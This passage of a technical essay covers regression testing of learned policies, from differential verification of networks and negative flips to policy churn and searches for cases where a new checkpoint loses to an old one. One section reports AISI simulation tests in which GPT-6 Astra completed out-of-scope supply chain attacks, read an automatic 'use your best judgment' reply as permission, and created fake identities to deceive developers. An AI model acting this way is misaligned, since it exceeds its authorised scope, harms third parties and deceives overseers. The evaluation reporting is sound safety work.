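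The paper's title gives its conclusion, and slow reactions by the aircraft can't explain the result. In an encounter that the paper lists second by second, the aircraft's heading relative to the other changes by 1.5 degrees per second under a weak turn and by 3 degrees per second as soon as the network commands a strong one. The network commands the weak turn for nine seconds, while the distance between the aircraft falls from 4,208 to 2,532 feet, and switches to the strong turn a second later.

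A collision under the network is not necessarily a regression, because the network may have reproduced a fault in the table. Proving that the network is worse than the table, rather than just unsafe, requires running both.

### Bounding the difference directly

Differential verification aims to prove how far apart the outputs of two networks can be over a range of inputs. Bounding each network separately and subtracting the bounds gives very loose results. For example, a neuron might compute 3x in the old network and 3.1x in the new one, for x between 0 and 10. The old output lies between 0 and 30 and the new one between 0 and 31, so subtracting these ranges shows only that the new output minus the old one lies between −30 and 31. But the difference is always 0.1x, so it actually lies between 0 and 1.

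The separate bounds are loose because they allow x to be 10 in one network and 0 in the other, although both receive the same input. With these bounds, even two identical copies of the old neuron would appear to differ by up to 30.

*ReluDiff* (2020), a method by Paulsen and colleagues, bounds how much the outputs of two neural networks can differ. It pairs each neuron in one network with its counterpart in the other and passes the range of their difference forward layer by layer. It works with networks built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If the inputs to two paired ReLUs differ by δ, their outputs differ by something between 0 and δ, so a ReLU can't enlarge a difference. The weights of the next layer can, but the calculation doesn't add the full range of each network at every neuron.

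*NeuroDiff* (2020) compares the two approaches on a small example. With separate bounds, the difference in output lies between −21.83 and 21.12. ReluDiff narrows this to between −3.11 and 2.56, less than a seventh of the width. ReluDiff still loses precision because it often replaces formulas in terms of the inputs with fixed numbers. NeuroDiff reduces this loss with finer approximations.

If the bound is still too wide, the program can divide the input range and repeat the calculation on each part. ReluDiff chooses which input to divide by comparing how strongly the two networks respond to each one. The amount of computation can grow quickly because a ReLU behaves differently for positive and negative inputs. If a network has 300 units whose inputs can have either sign, the program must consider 2³⁰⁰ combinations in the worst case.

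The pairing helps only if corresponding neurons do similar things. It therefore suits comparing a network with a copy whose weights have been rounded to save memory or have changed little in further training. Two networks trained from different random starting points may compute nearly the same function with quite different neurons, in which case pairing the neurons gives wide bounds.

Policies with memory are harder still, because a difference at one step affects the next. *DiffRNN* (2020) extends the approach to recurrent networks, which pass information from one step to the next. The simple rule for ReLUs doesn't work for these networks' smooth activation functions, because the difference in outputs depends on both the input and the gap between the two networks' inputs.

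### Equal outputs and equal outcomes

If a proof shows that no score differs by more than ε between the old and new networks, it guarantees that they issue the same advisory only in states where the old network's best score is more than 2ε above its second-best. This is because the best score can fall by at most ε and any other score can rise by at most ε. If an encounter is run once with each network, with the same disturbances, and stays within those states, the aircraft follow identical paths and the outcomes are the same.

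But when the advisory changes during an encounter, the aircraft must pass from states where one advisory scores best to states where another does. Near the crossing, the margin is small and the two networks can switch at different times. A one-second difference can be enough to cause an NMAC, as Chludzinski found with TCAS 7.1. After the switch, the aircraft are in different positions, and the networks also receive different previous advisories as input. A small ε therefore limits how often the networks disagree but not how far apart two encounters can end up.

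The opposite mistake is to treat every disagreement as a regression. At the point of no return described above, both "do not descend" and "climb at 1,500" allow a safe outcome, so two systems could differ there without either being worse. A new system must also disagree with the old one somewhere to improve on it. Proving equivalence is therefore a suitable goal when compressing a table, but too strict for an upgrade.

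A tester can use safe regions to sort the disagreements, because the regions don't depend on the table and apply to any version. If both advisories pass the safety condition, the difference is harmless within the model. If the old advisory passes and the new one fails, the state is a candidate regression. It is only a candidate because Jeannin and colleagues proved that their conditions are sufficient for safety, but not that they are necessary. The tester can simulate both systems from that state to see whether the new one actually fails, or use the state as a starting position for DAST.

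## What retraining changes, and what a fixed test suite catches

A proof needs an exact model of the encounter, and few learned policies have one. Developers of these policies usually check a new version by rerunning a fixed suite of tests. This works well for ordinary software, because engineers know which code a change has touched.

*SWE-191*, the regression testing entry in NASA's software engineering handbook, describes several ways to use that knowledge. An engineer can choose tests that together run every changed statement. Program slicing, which finds all the statements that can affect a given variable, may show which components a modification can reach. "Safe" selection methods try to pick every test whose output would differ on the modified program, so that, under certain conditions, no omitted test could have revealed a fault. NASA repeats all the software safety tests after even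 a minor change to safety-critical code.

The upgrade from TCAS 7.0 to 7.1 changed the reversal rules and one advisory. If those were the only changes, an encounter in which 7.0 issued no resolution advisory would end the same way under 7.1, so a tester could skip it.

A neural network's behavior depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Retraining changes almost all the weights, and nearly every weight contributes to nearly every output, so slicing would return the whole network and a safe selection method would return the whole test suite. The ACAS X table is an intermediate case. Changing the penalty for a reversal and recomputing the table can alter the costs in any situation that might later require a reversal, but engineers can at least compare the old and new tables entry by entry.

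### Negative flips

When a model improves on average, it usually gets worse on some cases. A negative flip is a test case that the old model gets right and the retrained model gets wrong, and the negative flip rate is the share of all test cases that are negative flips. This rate is the same quantity as R / N in the comparison of collision avoidance systems, with a wrong answer in place of an NMAC.

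Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, measured this rate for image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. In their simplest experiment, they trained a network, ResNet-18, twice on the same data. They also replaced it with two larger networks. The last column here can be calculated from the other three, because the drop in the error rate equals improvements minus regressions.

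| Update | Old error | New error | Negative flips | Positive flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, trained again | 30.24% | 30.29% | 6.44% | 6.39% |
| ResNet-18 to ResNet-50 | 30.24% | 25.85% | 4.89% | 9.28% |
| ResNet-18 to DenseNet-161 | 30.24% | 22.86% | 4.03% | 11.41% |

The first update barely changed average accuracy, but about one image in 16 went from right to wrong. The upgrade to ResNet-50 introduced about one new error for every two it fixed. Even when ResNet-152 replaced AlexNet, a much weaker network from 2012, about 3 percent of images went from right to wrong.

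Starting from existing weights doesn't prevent negative flips. On iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of plants and animals, Yan and colleagues fine-tuned two models from the same pretrained network, and 7.77 percent of the images flipped. They also continued training an old ImageNet model on additional data, and the updated model still had negative flips.

Yan and colleagues estimated uncertainty from a group of separately trained networks and found that it did not clearly separate the flipped images from the rest. The flipped images tended to have high uncertainty, but so did many others. Rerunning only the cases on which the model is least certain may therefore not reliably find the flips.

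### Policy churn

In reinforcement learning, a policy's choices can change much faster than its score. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022), Schaul, Barreto and colleagues studied agents that learn to play Atari games by estimating the value of each action and choosing the one with the highest estimate. They measured the share of states in which the preferred action changes after one gradient update, a small adjustment of the weights. For DQN, a standard algorithm of this kind, the share was about 10 percent. At that rate, over ten million updates, the agent changes its choice about a million times in an average state.

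This was far more than specialists expected. Schaul and colleagues asked more than 50 practitioners, including three of DQN's inventors, how many updates it takes for the preferred action to change in 10 percent of states. The median answer was 1,000.

Much of the change in an agent's behavior has no effect on its score. Late in training, when performance had leveled off, the preferred action still changed in about 5 percent of states per update. This happened even in Pong, where the policy was arguably already optimal. Most of these changes were between actions that do different things, so swaps between equivalent actions explain only a minority of them.

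Schaul and colleagues then looked for the cause by changing one part of the training at a time. Churn stayed high when they fixed the data distribution and when they replaced the agent's moving learning targets with observed returns. It fell sharply when they froze most of the network and trained only a linear function on top. It also fell under an algorithm that widens the gap between the values of the best and second-best actions, because small changes in the values are then less likely to change which action ranks first. For the same reason, the networks that compress the ACAS X tables disagree with them mostly where two advisories have similar costs. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) adds that churn in the value estimates and churn in the policy reinforce each other and bias later updates.

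Churn also helps the agent learn, because it makes the agent try different actions. When Schaul and colleagues removed both churn and deliberate random moves, the agent's performance collapsed in most games.

Because of churn, two versions of a policy that are one update apart late in training can have the same average score and still fail different encounters. A team's choice of when to stop training therefore partly determines which failures the released policy has.

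### Separating the change from the noise

Yan and colleagues' first experiment shows that a raw count of flips can mislead. Training the same network again caused more flips than either upgrade, partly because a more accurate model has fewer errors left that could be flips. To allow for this, they divide the flip rate by the rate to expect if the two models' errors were unrelated:

(1 − old error) · (new error)

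For the repeated ResNet-18, this is 0.6976 · 0.3029, or 21.1 percent, and the measured rate of 6.44 percent is 30 percent of that. For the upgrade to ResNet-50, the ratio is 27 percent. By this measure, changing the architecture rearranged the errors slightly less than repeating the training did.

These ratios describe a whole test set. To find out why a particular case flipped, a team can train several copies with the old method and several with the new one, varying only the random seed within each group. The figures below are invented.

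| Test case | Old method: copies that pass | New method: copies that pass | Likely cause of a flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | the change in method |
| B | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 | training noise |
| C | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | unclear |

The difference in C, two failures in ten compared with none, can easily happen by chance. The flip in B is weak evidence about the new method, but it still matters to users, because the one copy they receive may fail. The team could release a copy that passes B, though that copy will probably fail some other borderline case. Fixing A requires a change to the data or the training objective.

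Developers can afford to train ten copies of a small driving or flight policy, but not of a large language model. When a new large model does worse than the old one, they usually can't tell whether a model from another training run would also have done worse.

Models that choose their outputs partly at random add a second kind of noise. Suppose an agent passes a test 80 percent of the time, both before and after an update. If a tester runs each version once, the probability of seeing a regression is 0.8 · 0.2, or 16 percent. In a suite of 500 such tests, the tester would see about 80 regressions and 80 improvements even though the pass rates had not changed.

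Repeated runs reduce this noise slowly. With 20 runs per version, the difference between the two pass rates has a standard error of about 13 percentage points, so only a drop of about 25 points or more stands out. To have a good chance of detecting a drop from 80 to 70 percent, the tester needs about 290 runs of each version. Even then, a test at the usual 5 percent threshold will flag about 12 of 500 unchanged cases as worse. The tester should therefore rerun the flagged cases with new seeds before calling any of them regressions. The check on DAST regressions with fresh continuations works the same way.

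The tester doesn't have to run every test the same number of times. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes a tool called optstop that keeps running an evaluation where uncertainty is high and stops where the estimates are precise or stable enough.

### Successive language models in one simulated test

On September 28, 2026, AISI published a comparison of three OpenAI models in a simulated security test. It measured how often each model completed a supply chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they depend on, against targets outside the scope of the test. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the rates:

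- GPT-5.5: none
- GPT-5.6 Sol: 6.3 percent of runs
- GPT-6 Astra: 29.2 percent of runs

The gap between the last two is probably too large to be sampling noise. If each had 48 runs, the smallest equal number that gives both percentages, the counts would be 3 and 14. If the runs were also independent, a gap that wide would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. This doesn't show which part of GPT-6 Astra's development caused the increase.

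All the models ran in the same simulation, but as with the aircraft, encounters that start identically can diverge once the systems act differently. GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgment, which it sometimes treated as approval. The two older models never asked, so they never received that reply and faced a slightly different test.

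AISI ran the tests with the classifiers designed to block such activity turned off, so the rates don't apply to the released product. AISI names simulation awareness as the main limitation, because a model may behave differently if it notices signs of a simulation.

Part of the increase may also reflect ability, since failed attempts don't count as completed attacks. In a later AISI test, the models had to take control of a simulated company network with no planted attack path. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. But AISI also found that GPT-6 Astra engaged in unsanctioned activity more often, including creating fake identities to deceive developers, so ability is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

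In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports a change in the opposite direction, with the new model better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorized scope. Its evidence includes a new set of alignment evaluations, and it describes a simulation with more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent. Both findings can be true, because the new model may stay within its scope more often over a broad set of tasks but less often in AISI's scenario. The average would then hide a regression in that scenario. The classifiers may also account for some of the disagreement.

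The network test shows another weakness of pass rates. GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra both succeeded in every completed run, but the median run took 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra. A suite that records only passes and failures misses such changes until they are large enough to alter an outcome. Recording a margin as well, as DAST does with miss distance, would reveal them earlier.

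### Choosing which driving scenarios to rerun

Repeating tests multiplies the computation a suite needs, and each run of a driving model is a simulated drive. In the doctoral thesis *Testing Deep Learning Systems* (2025/26), Ali looks for ways to rerun fewer of these drives when testing lane-keeping models that learned to steer by imitation.

Since the tester can't trace a change in the weights to particular roads, Ali's method groups roads by how they look and how the car behaves on them. It works as follows:

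1. Divide each road into sections according to its curvature.
2. Measure how different the sections are in shape.
3. Measure how differently the car drove them, using records of earlier runs.
4. Group similar sections into clusters.
5. Select roads that cover the clusters, and decide which to run first.

The method reduced the resources needed to run the tests by up to 89 percent and kept most of the scenarios that caused failures. It also found faults earlier than random ordering or selection by shape or behavior alone. At an 89 percent reduction, a team could run about nine reduced suites with the resources needed for one full suite and use the extra runs to measure noise.

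However, "the majority" could still exclude many failures, and the evaluation counts failures rather than regressions. Selecting a scenario that both the old and the new model fail raises the score, even though it is not a regression. A selection that keeps most failures could therefore still drop a large share of the regressions.

The records of earlier runs are also the part most likely to be out of date after retraining. Ali found that a selection based on one driving model only partly works for another. Some roads are hard for both models, but others are hard for only one. Ali also converted more than 32,000 road scenarios from one simulator's format to another with almost no geometric error, but the outcomes still differed substantially when different driving models ran them. If a retrained model drives differently enough, roads that belonged in the same cluster for its predecessor may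 no longer be interchangeable. Rerunning the full suite from time to time would show when the clusters need updating.

### Training for fewer flips

Developers can also try to prevent negative flips during training. The simplest method is to give more weight to training examples that the old model gets right, but it only reduced the flip rate for the repeated ResNet-18 from 6.44 to 5.72 percent. Yan and colleagues did better with focal distillation, which adds a penalty for each training example:

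[α + β · (1 if the old model is right, otherwise 0)] · D

D is the distance between the two models' outputs, and α and β are constants. Setting α = 1 and β = 0 is ordinary distillation, in which the new model imitates the old one whether the old one is right or wrong, and it gave a flip rate of 3.90 percent. Imitating the old model only where it was right, with α = 0 and β = 1, gave 5.25 percent. The best setting, α = 1 and β = 5, gave 2.35 percent, with an error rate of 30.47 percent instead of 30.29. Raising β to 20, which puts much more weight on the old model's correct answers, increased the flip rate to 6.94 percent and the error rate to 33.55 percent.

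The drawback is easier to see when the new model is supposed to be better. For the upgrade from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50, focal distillation lowered negative flips from 4.89 to 2.92 percent but raised the new model's error rate from 25.85 to 26.53 percent. By the same subtraction as before, positive flips fell from 9.28 to 6.63 percent, so the method gave up about 1.3 improvements for each regression it prevented. When an update combined a larger network with more training data, focal distillation shrank the drop in the error rate by about a third. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse a new failure is than an old one that remains.

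Averaging the outputs of several models avoids this trade-off. Yan and colleagues trained two separate groups of 16 ResNet-18 networks and averaged the outputs within each group. The flip rate between the two groups was 1.70 percent, and the error rate fell to about 26 percent. Averaging removes much of the noise from individual training runs, but each prediction takes 16 times as much computation.

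Later work sets a limit on the flip rate. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes a method by Xie and colleagues that requires the negative flip rate to be zero or below a chosen constant. They then relax this requirement into a distillation term, so training encourages the model to stay within the limit but doesn't guarantee it. The 2026 paper applies the idea to models that answer questions about images and should decline the unanswerable ones. Its system, ReFrain, keeps a single answering model and can only replace an answer with an abstention. It therefore loses a correct answer only when it abstains needlessly, and a threshold set on held-out images limits how often that happens. This control is possible because the update is so restricted, whereas a retrained driving policy can fail in ways that its predecessor never did.

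### Situations nobody wrote down

All these methods measure or limit flips on cases that somebody has collected. If a suite of N cases is a random sample of the situations a system will face, and a run shows no regressions, the regression rate across all those situations is probably below 3/N. This bound doesn't apply to a suite that engineers assembled by hand.

A suite can also include a case without testing the property that changed. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) extends the concept of negative flips to robustness. An updated classifier may still label an image correctly but lose its predecessor's resistance to small, deliberate alterations. Both classifiers would pass a suite containing only the original image.

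Suites also grow mostly out of past failures. NASA recommends keeping tests that previously found errors, and OpenAI used regression tests to check GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) from earlier testing periods. Such tests are good at catching old faults that return, but cases the baseline has always handled produce no bug reports to build tests from. OpenAI also ran new rounds of automated attacks on the model, which can find faults that no earlier test recorded. AISI considers information from earlier incidents valuable but says a full assessment also requires "spotting novel failures that have not occurred in prior models", which it calls an open technical question.

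A fixed test suite could miss the DAST encounter with two high vertical rates. TCAS issued no RA in it, so if it had happened in service, the radar stations that record RAs would not have logged it, and nobody would have had a reason to add it to a suite.

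## Searching for cases where a learned policy loses to a reference policy

A search can find situations that nobody has thought to put in a test suite. Researchers have searched, mostly in games and simulated control tasks, for starting positions from which a learned policy does worse than a reference policy. The reference may be an earlier checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved during training), a hand-written program, a planner or a policy trained for the purpose.

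### Why regret keeps the cases solvable

The comparison comes from research on training. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) had one program generate tasks, such as mazes, for an agent to learn from. If the program earns reward whenever the agent fails, it can simply wall off the exit, and the agent learns nothing from a maze without a solution. Their algorithm, PAIRED, trains a second agent alongside the first and rewards the program with

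regret = second agent's return − first agent's return

A walled-off maze now earns the program no reward, because both agents score zero. The program has to build mazes that the second agent solves and the first doesn't, and the second agent's success proves that the maze can be solved. The DAST reward likewise gives no credit for failures that both systems share.

Strictly, regret is the gap in score between a policy and the best possible one. The best policy is seldom available, but a reference policy gives a lower bound on regret. If the reference earns 5 points more than the tested policy from the same start, the best policy earns at least 5 more. A reference that plays badly gives a low or negative bound, which is of little use for judging the tested policy.

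AIProbe (2025), a tool for testing autonomous agents, uses a search-based planner as the reference. If the planner solves a task and the agent doesn't, the tool counts the failure as the agent's error. If the planner finds no solution, the tool treats the task as unsolvable. Unlike an earlier checkpoint of the agent, a planner doesn't inherit weaknesses from the agent's training. But a planner that runs out of time hasn't shown that no solution exists. A planner with access to the simulator's full state may also solve tasks that no agent with limited sensors could, and the comparison would then count missing information as the agent's error.

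### A strong football policy against its own checkpoints

Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, tested TiZero, a policy that plays simulated 11-a-side football. TiZero had trained for 45 days on a large computing cluster and beat earlier learned policies by a wide margin. Their method, MADRID, compares TiZero with 51 reference policies, made up of 48 checkpoints from its training and the game's easy, medium and hard built-in bots.

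A test begins from a chosen position of the ball and the 20 outfield players and lasts at most 128 steps, compared with 3,000 for a full game. It ends early if either team scores. Let V(A, B) be 1 if policy A scores against policy B, −1 if B scores, and 0 if neither does. Then

regret = V(reference, TiZero) − V(TiZero, TiZero)

The first term comes from cross-play, in which the reference policy controls the first team and TiZero controls the second. The second term comes from self-play, in which TiZero controls both teams. Both matches have the same starting position and opponent, so they differ only in which policy controls the first team.

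| Cross-play | Self-play | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| reference scores | no goal | 1 |
| no goal | first team concedes | 1 |
| reference scores | first team concedes | 2 |
| reference scores | first team scores | 0 |

The last row covers positions that are easy for any policy, such as having the ball in front of an open goal. The search discards these just as it discards hopeless ones.

High regret can reflect a weakness in attack or in defense, and you can't tell which from the value alone. When the reference policy scores against TiZero but TiZero doesn't score against itself, TiZero has both missed a chance that a weaker policy took and failed to defend against that policy.

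MADRID stores the positions it finds in an archive with one cell for each combination of ball location and reference policy. It divides the field into 160 areas, so the archive has 160 · 51 = 8,160 cells. The search fills it as follows:

1. Place the players and the ball at random, and use these positions to start the archive.
2. Pick a stored position together with its reference policy.
3. Shift the players and the ball by small random amounts.
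4. Play the new position four times and average the regret.
5. Find the cell that matches the new ball location, and store the position there if the cell is empty or holds one with lower regret.

The archive keeps the search from returning many versions of one failure, as DAST did. A position with the ball near the corner flag competes for a place in the archive only with similar positions.

Keeping a separate layer for each reference policy matters because the worst situation depends on the opponent. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) plots regret for 16 random environments against each opponent, in related work on training agents for laser tag and car racing. The pair with the highest regret did not combine the environment and opponent that were each hardest on average.

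### Which references exposed the worst weaknesses

On random positions, the average regret was slightly below zero, because TiZero plays better than all the references there. A nominally weaker policy outperformed TiZero in about 90 percent of the positions that MADRID generated, which an ordinary evaluation would not have tested. On average across the references, the reference scored against TiZero in about 70 percent of matches, and most of the others ended without a goal.

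Regret rose with the strength of the reference policy. Checkpoints from late in training exposed the most severe weaknesses, and the three bots did about as well at this as checkpoints from the middle of training. One likely reason is that a stronger reference gives a tighter lower bound on regret. It can also reach and exploit more of the situations that TiZero handles badly. This is convenient for testing an upgrade, because the natural baseline is the version just before the new one.

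Some of the weaknesses are easy to describe:

- TiZero passes to players who are clearly offside, while the reference runs at the goal and scores.
- It sometimes shoots into its own goal.
- Its players always sprint, and its defenders try to block opponents instead of tackling them, so an opponent who walks with the ball can get past three of them.
- It often shoots from a narrow angle when a short run toward the center would give a better shot.

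The bots also showed that TiZero tends not to pass to teammates in better positions, which the bots do consistently. The most common failure they revealed was hesitating before a shot, which gives the goalkeeper or a defender time to take the ball.

Samvelyan and colleagues also made a comparison for MADRID that Lee and colleagues did not make for DAST. They ran a version that kept the archive but drew every new position at random. It nearly matched MADRID early on, then fell behind because it couldn't build on positions it had already found. So directed search has an advantage over random sampling even when the random method keeps its best result for every part of the field.

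The regret values are noisy because the game is random and each value comes from only four repetitions. Suppose the reference were an exact copy of TiZero, and each scored half the time from a certain kind of position without ever conceding. There would be a (1/2)⁸, or 1 in 256, chance that the copy scored in all four cross-play matches and TiZero scored in none of the four self-play matches. Among 5,000 such positions, about 20 would show the maximum regret of 1 by luck, and an archive that stores the highest value in each cell would keep them. The offside passes and the walking opponents are too systematic to be luck, but some of the archive's other entries may be. Replaying each stored position with new random draws would show how many.

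The archive also doesn't record how likely each scenario is. MADRID draws players' positions independently across the field, so it can produce arrangements that would never come up in a match. DAST, by contrast, gives unlikely pilot behavior a lower reward. Each MADRID search run took about eight and a half days on one graphics processor. If every reference policy and each of the three random seeds needed its own run, the 153 runs would take about three and a half processor-years.

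### Bringing two agents to the same point

MADRID can place players anywhere, but many simulators can only start an episode from the beginning. To test two agents late in an episode, a tester needs another way to get both of them there. In *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, Tappler, Cano and colleagues (2022) did this for the video game Super Mario Bros. by replaying a fixed list of actions and then handing control to the agent.

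They first ran a depth-first search, which tries one action after another, goes back whenever it reaches a dead end, and stops when it completes the level. It repeats each action because the game may respond at random. To see every outcome that has a probability of at least p with confidence c, the search needs

log(1 − c) / log(1 − p)

repetitions, or 22 for p = 0.1 and c = 90 percent. The result is a reference trace, a sequence of actions that finishes the level. The points where the search had to back out of a wrong move are boundary states, from which one bad action can make failure certain.

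The safety tests start at these boundary states. Each test replays the reference trace up to the boundary, lets the agent choose the next 40 actions, and records whether the agent fails. A solution exists, as it does when regret is positive, because the reference trace continues from the same point to the end of the level. Every agent could have used this solution, since it requires only fast running and jumping to the right, which all of them could do.

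After 80,000 training episodes, the agent with only those two moves failed about 10 percent of the basic tests, and the agent with the largest set of moves failed about 38 percent. Starting tests a few steps before or after a boundary exposed more failures. The search took minutes on a laptop, while training had taken days on a cluster.

The same study compares agents at 20,000 and 80,000 episodes. Among the briefly trained agents, the safest had the lowest reward, while among the well-trained ones, the safest had the highest. Across agents, stages of training and test suites, the correlation between failure frequency and average reward was −0.7. A developer who compares two checkpoints by reward alone can therefore miss a loss of safety. However, the comparison averages over all boundary states, so it doesn't show whether longer training made an agent worse in any particular state. With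 ten runs per state, the standard error of the difference between two agents can reach 22 percentage points, so only large regressions in a single state would be noticeable.

A single reference trace covers only one route through the level. In *Learning Environment Models with Continuous Stochastic Dynamics*, Tappler, Muškardin and colleagues (2023) learn a model of the whole task. They record an agent's episodes, compress each observation to a few numbers, and group similar observations into clusters. An algorithm then merges the recorded sequences into an automaton, a finite set of states with a probability for each move between them. It assigns points in the same cluster to different states if what follows them differs. Probabilistic model checking computes the actions most likely to complete the task, and trying those actions in the simulator gives new data to correct the automaton. In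 a lunar landing task, policies computed this way did at least as well as policies from deep reinforcement learning.

The 2024 version of the paper uses the automata for differential testing. The automaton lists the situations to cover, and the tests bring pairs of agents into the same situations and compare how often each fails. These tests revealed significant differences between agents. However, two positions in the same cluster count as the same situation even if they differ slightly in speed or angle. Near a boundary, such a small variation can decide the outcome, so a tester should confirm any difference between agents by starting both from identical simulator states, where the simulator allows it.

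### A challenger trained on the tested policy's own records

Some policies have no earlier version that is useful as a baseline. He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from the Test*, build a baseline from the records of safety testing. They first spend two hours searching for the tested agent's failures and save every episode. They then train a new agent, the challenger, on these records alone, without further simulation. A second search varies the starting state and reports every case in which the challenger earns more reward than the tested agent. Their method, DELTA, prioritizes starting states that are unlike earlier ones, that lead the two agents to behave differently, and that give the challenger a large advantage.

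The table gives each agent's mean reward over 100 episodes and the average number of reported cases for the type of challenger that found the most.

| Task | Tested agent | Challenger | Cases the challenger won |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 495.7 | 496.0 | 106 |
| MountainCar | −129.8 | −128.2 | 3,752 |
| Acrobot | −81.3 | −84.2 | 5,450 |
| Hopper | 3,162.3 | 3,204.4 | 1,739 |
| Walker2D | 3,925.5 | 4,004.0 | 1,543 |

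The averages are close, and in Acrobot, where the agent swings a jointed pendulum up to a target height, the challenger is slightly worse. The search still found thousands of starting states from which the challenger did better. Like negative flips in image classifiers, these cases are hard to see in the average.

The counts depend on what qualifies as a case. He and colleagues define a case as one where the challenger wins by more than a margin δ, but they set δ to 0 in all their experiments. In Acrobot, a policy loses one point for each step before the pendulum reaches the target, so reaching it one step later than the challenger counts as a case. A tester looking for regressions would want to use a larger δ or to count only failures.

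They also compared relative search with three existing methods that search for crashes. With the same challenger as judge and the same two hours, DELTA found 34 to 92 percent more cases than the best of the three, depending on the task. This resembles a comparison that Lee and colleagues did not make, between DAST and search followed by replay. The result favors searching for the difference directly, although a case here means lower reward, which the crash-seeking methods weren't built to find.

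When He and colleagues removed the challenger's advantage from the search, it found 59 percent fewer cases in Acrobot and 19 to 38 percent fewer in the other tasks. They call the challenger's advantage the most important part of the method, but removing either of the other two parts caused similar losses in several tasks. The evidence that all three parts help is therefore stronger than the evidence that this one matters most.

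All these tasks give the same result every time from the same start. For a version of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with random gusts of wind, He and colleagues ran each agent five times from every starting state. They reported a case only if the challenger did better at the 5 percent level on a Mann-Whitney test, which compares the ranks of two sets of results. DELTA found 88 cases on average. With five runs each, a challenger no better than the other agent would pass this test by luck in about 1 in 21 starting states, so a search through 1,800 states would find about that many. The three crash-seeking methods found only 25 to 32 cases with the same test, which suggests that DELTA's lead isn't all luck. Rerunning the 88 cases would show how many are real.

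### Grouping the cases into regions

A list of 3,752 cases is too long to read, and most entries may be near copies of others. In MountainCar, where a weak engine has to rock a car up a hill, the starting states differ only in position. He et al. divided the range of starting positions into 100 intervals, and the 3,752 cases fell into about 58 of them.

They also grouped cases by what the tested agent did, repeatedly merging similar sequences of states until the remaining groups were all further apart than a chosen cutoff distance. MountainCar had three or four groups whatever the cutoff. CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, went from about 100 groups to 4 when the cutoff tripled. The number of distinct failures therefore depends partly on the tester's choice of cutoff, and counts from two reports are comparable only if both use the same one.

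Clustering also helps when the policies are two versions of one autonomous system. The tester runs both versions over many scenario settings, keeps the settings where the new version scores worse, and groups neighboring settings into regions. For a driving system, one region might contain left turns in rain with a fast oncoming car. An engineer can work from that description more easily than from the list of coordinates for a single failed drive.

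A region is also better evidence than an isolated case. If the new version is worse in rainy left turns, new scenarios from that region should show the difference too. Suppose 40 new scenarios from one region contain 11 regressions and 1 improvement, and 40 from another contain 4 of each. The first region needs a repair, while the differences in the second are probably normal variation in errors between training runs. Testers should fix a region's boundary before sampling new scenarios from it, because a region fitted around known regressions will always look worse than its surroundings.

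### Running DAST on an old and a new checkpoint

None of these studies searches for regressions between a released policy and its retrained successor using likely disturbances and confirming the failure rates. The procedure below combines their methods with DAST and is not a published protocol. The new checkpoint is the system under test, and the old one is the baseline.

1. Define failure, and set the smallest drop in the success rate that matters, for example 20 percentage points.
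2. Draw initial states from the conditions expected in use. Start both checkpoints from the same state, and give both simulators the same seed at each step.
3. Let the search vary the initial state and the disturbances. Run each checkpoint five times on every candidate.
4. Rank the candidates by the old checkpoint's success rate minus the new one's, plus λ · log p, where p is the probability density of the initial state and disturbances and λ sets the weight on likelihood.
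5. Rerun the 100 best candidates 100 times per checkpoint with new random draws, and keep those where the drop exceeds the limit.
6. Swap the roles and repeat the search to find improvements.
7. Group the confirmed regressions into regions, and save them as tests.

Step 3 repeats each run because a stochastic policy can do well or badly in a single run by chance. The search should not control the policy's own random draws, or it would pick out cases where one policy was merely unlucky, even if the two policies were identical. Each policy therefore needs its own random number generator. If a policy shared a generator with the disturbances, drawing more random numbers would also change the disturbances that follow.

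Five runs of each checkpoint are enough to rank candidate starting states but not to confirm them. Suppose both checkpoints succeed 80 percent of the time from every state. Five runs of each will show the old one ahead by 60 points or more in about 2 percent of states, so a search through 3,000 unrelated states would produce about 65 false candidates. Rerunning each candidate 100 times with both checkpoints would eliminate nearly all of these, because a gap of even 20 points would then appear by luck only about once in several thousand states.

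The fresh runs also measure the size of a real drop. If the old checkpoint succeeds in 9 of 10 runs and the new one in 6 of 10, the true difference could plausibly be anything from −6 to 66 percentage points. If they succeed in 92 and 61 of 100 runs each, the plausible range is about 20 to 42 points. The limit in step 5 should apply to the lower end of the range if false alarms are the bigger problem, and to the middle if missed regressions are.

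Working in two stages reduces the number of episodes needed. With 3,000 candidates, the first stage takes 3,000 · 5 · 2 = 30,000 episodes and the second takes 100 · 100 · 2 = 20,000. Running every candidate 100 times per checkpoint would take 600,000.

A useful control run uses the old checkpoint as both the system under test and the baseline. Any regression that survives step 5 in this run comes from luck or a simulator fault, such as a disturbance that the seed doesn't control. If the control yields 3 confirmed cases and the real search yields 5, the upgrade has probably introduced few regressions that the search can find.

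Churn between training runs produces both regressions and improvements, so it is a more likely explanation for 12 confirmed regressions if the reverse search in step 6 finds 15 improvements than if it finds none. The counts are comparable only if both searches use the same initial states and the same number of episodes.

Each saved test should include the initial state, the disturbances and both policies' success rates. A later version has to reach a certain rate, say 80 successes in 100 runs, because a single run can fail by chance.

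### What a weak or related baseline hides

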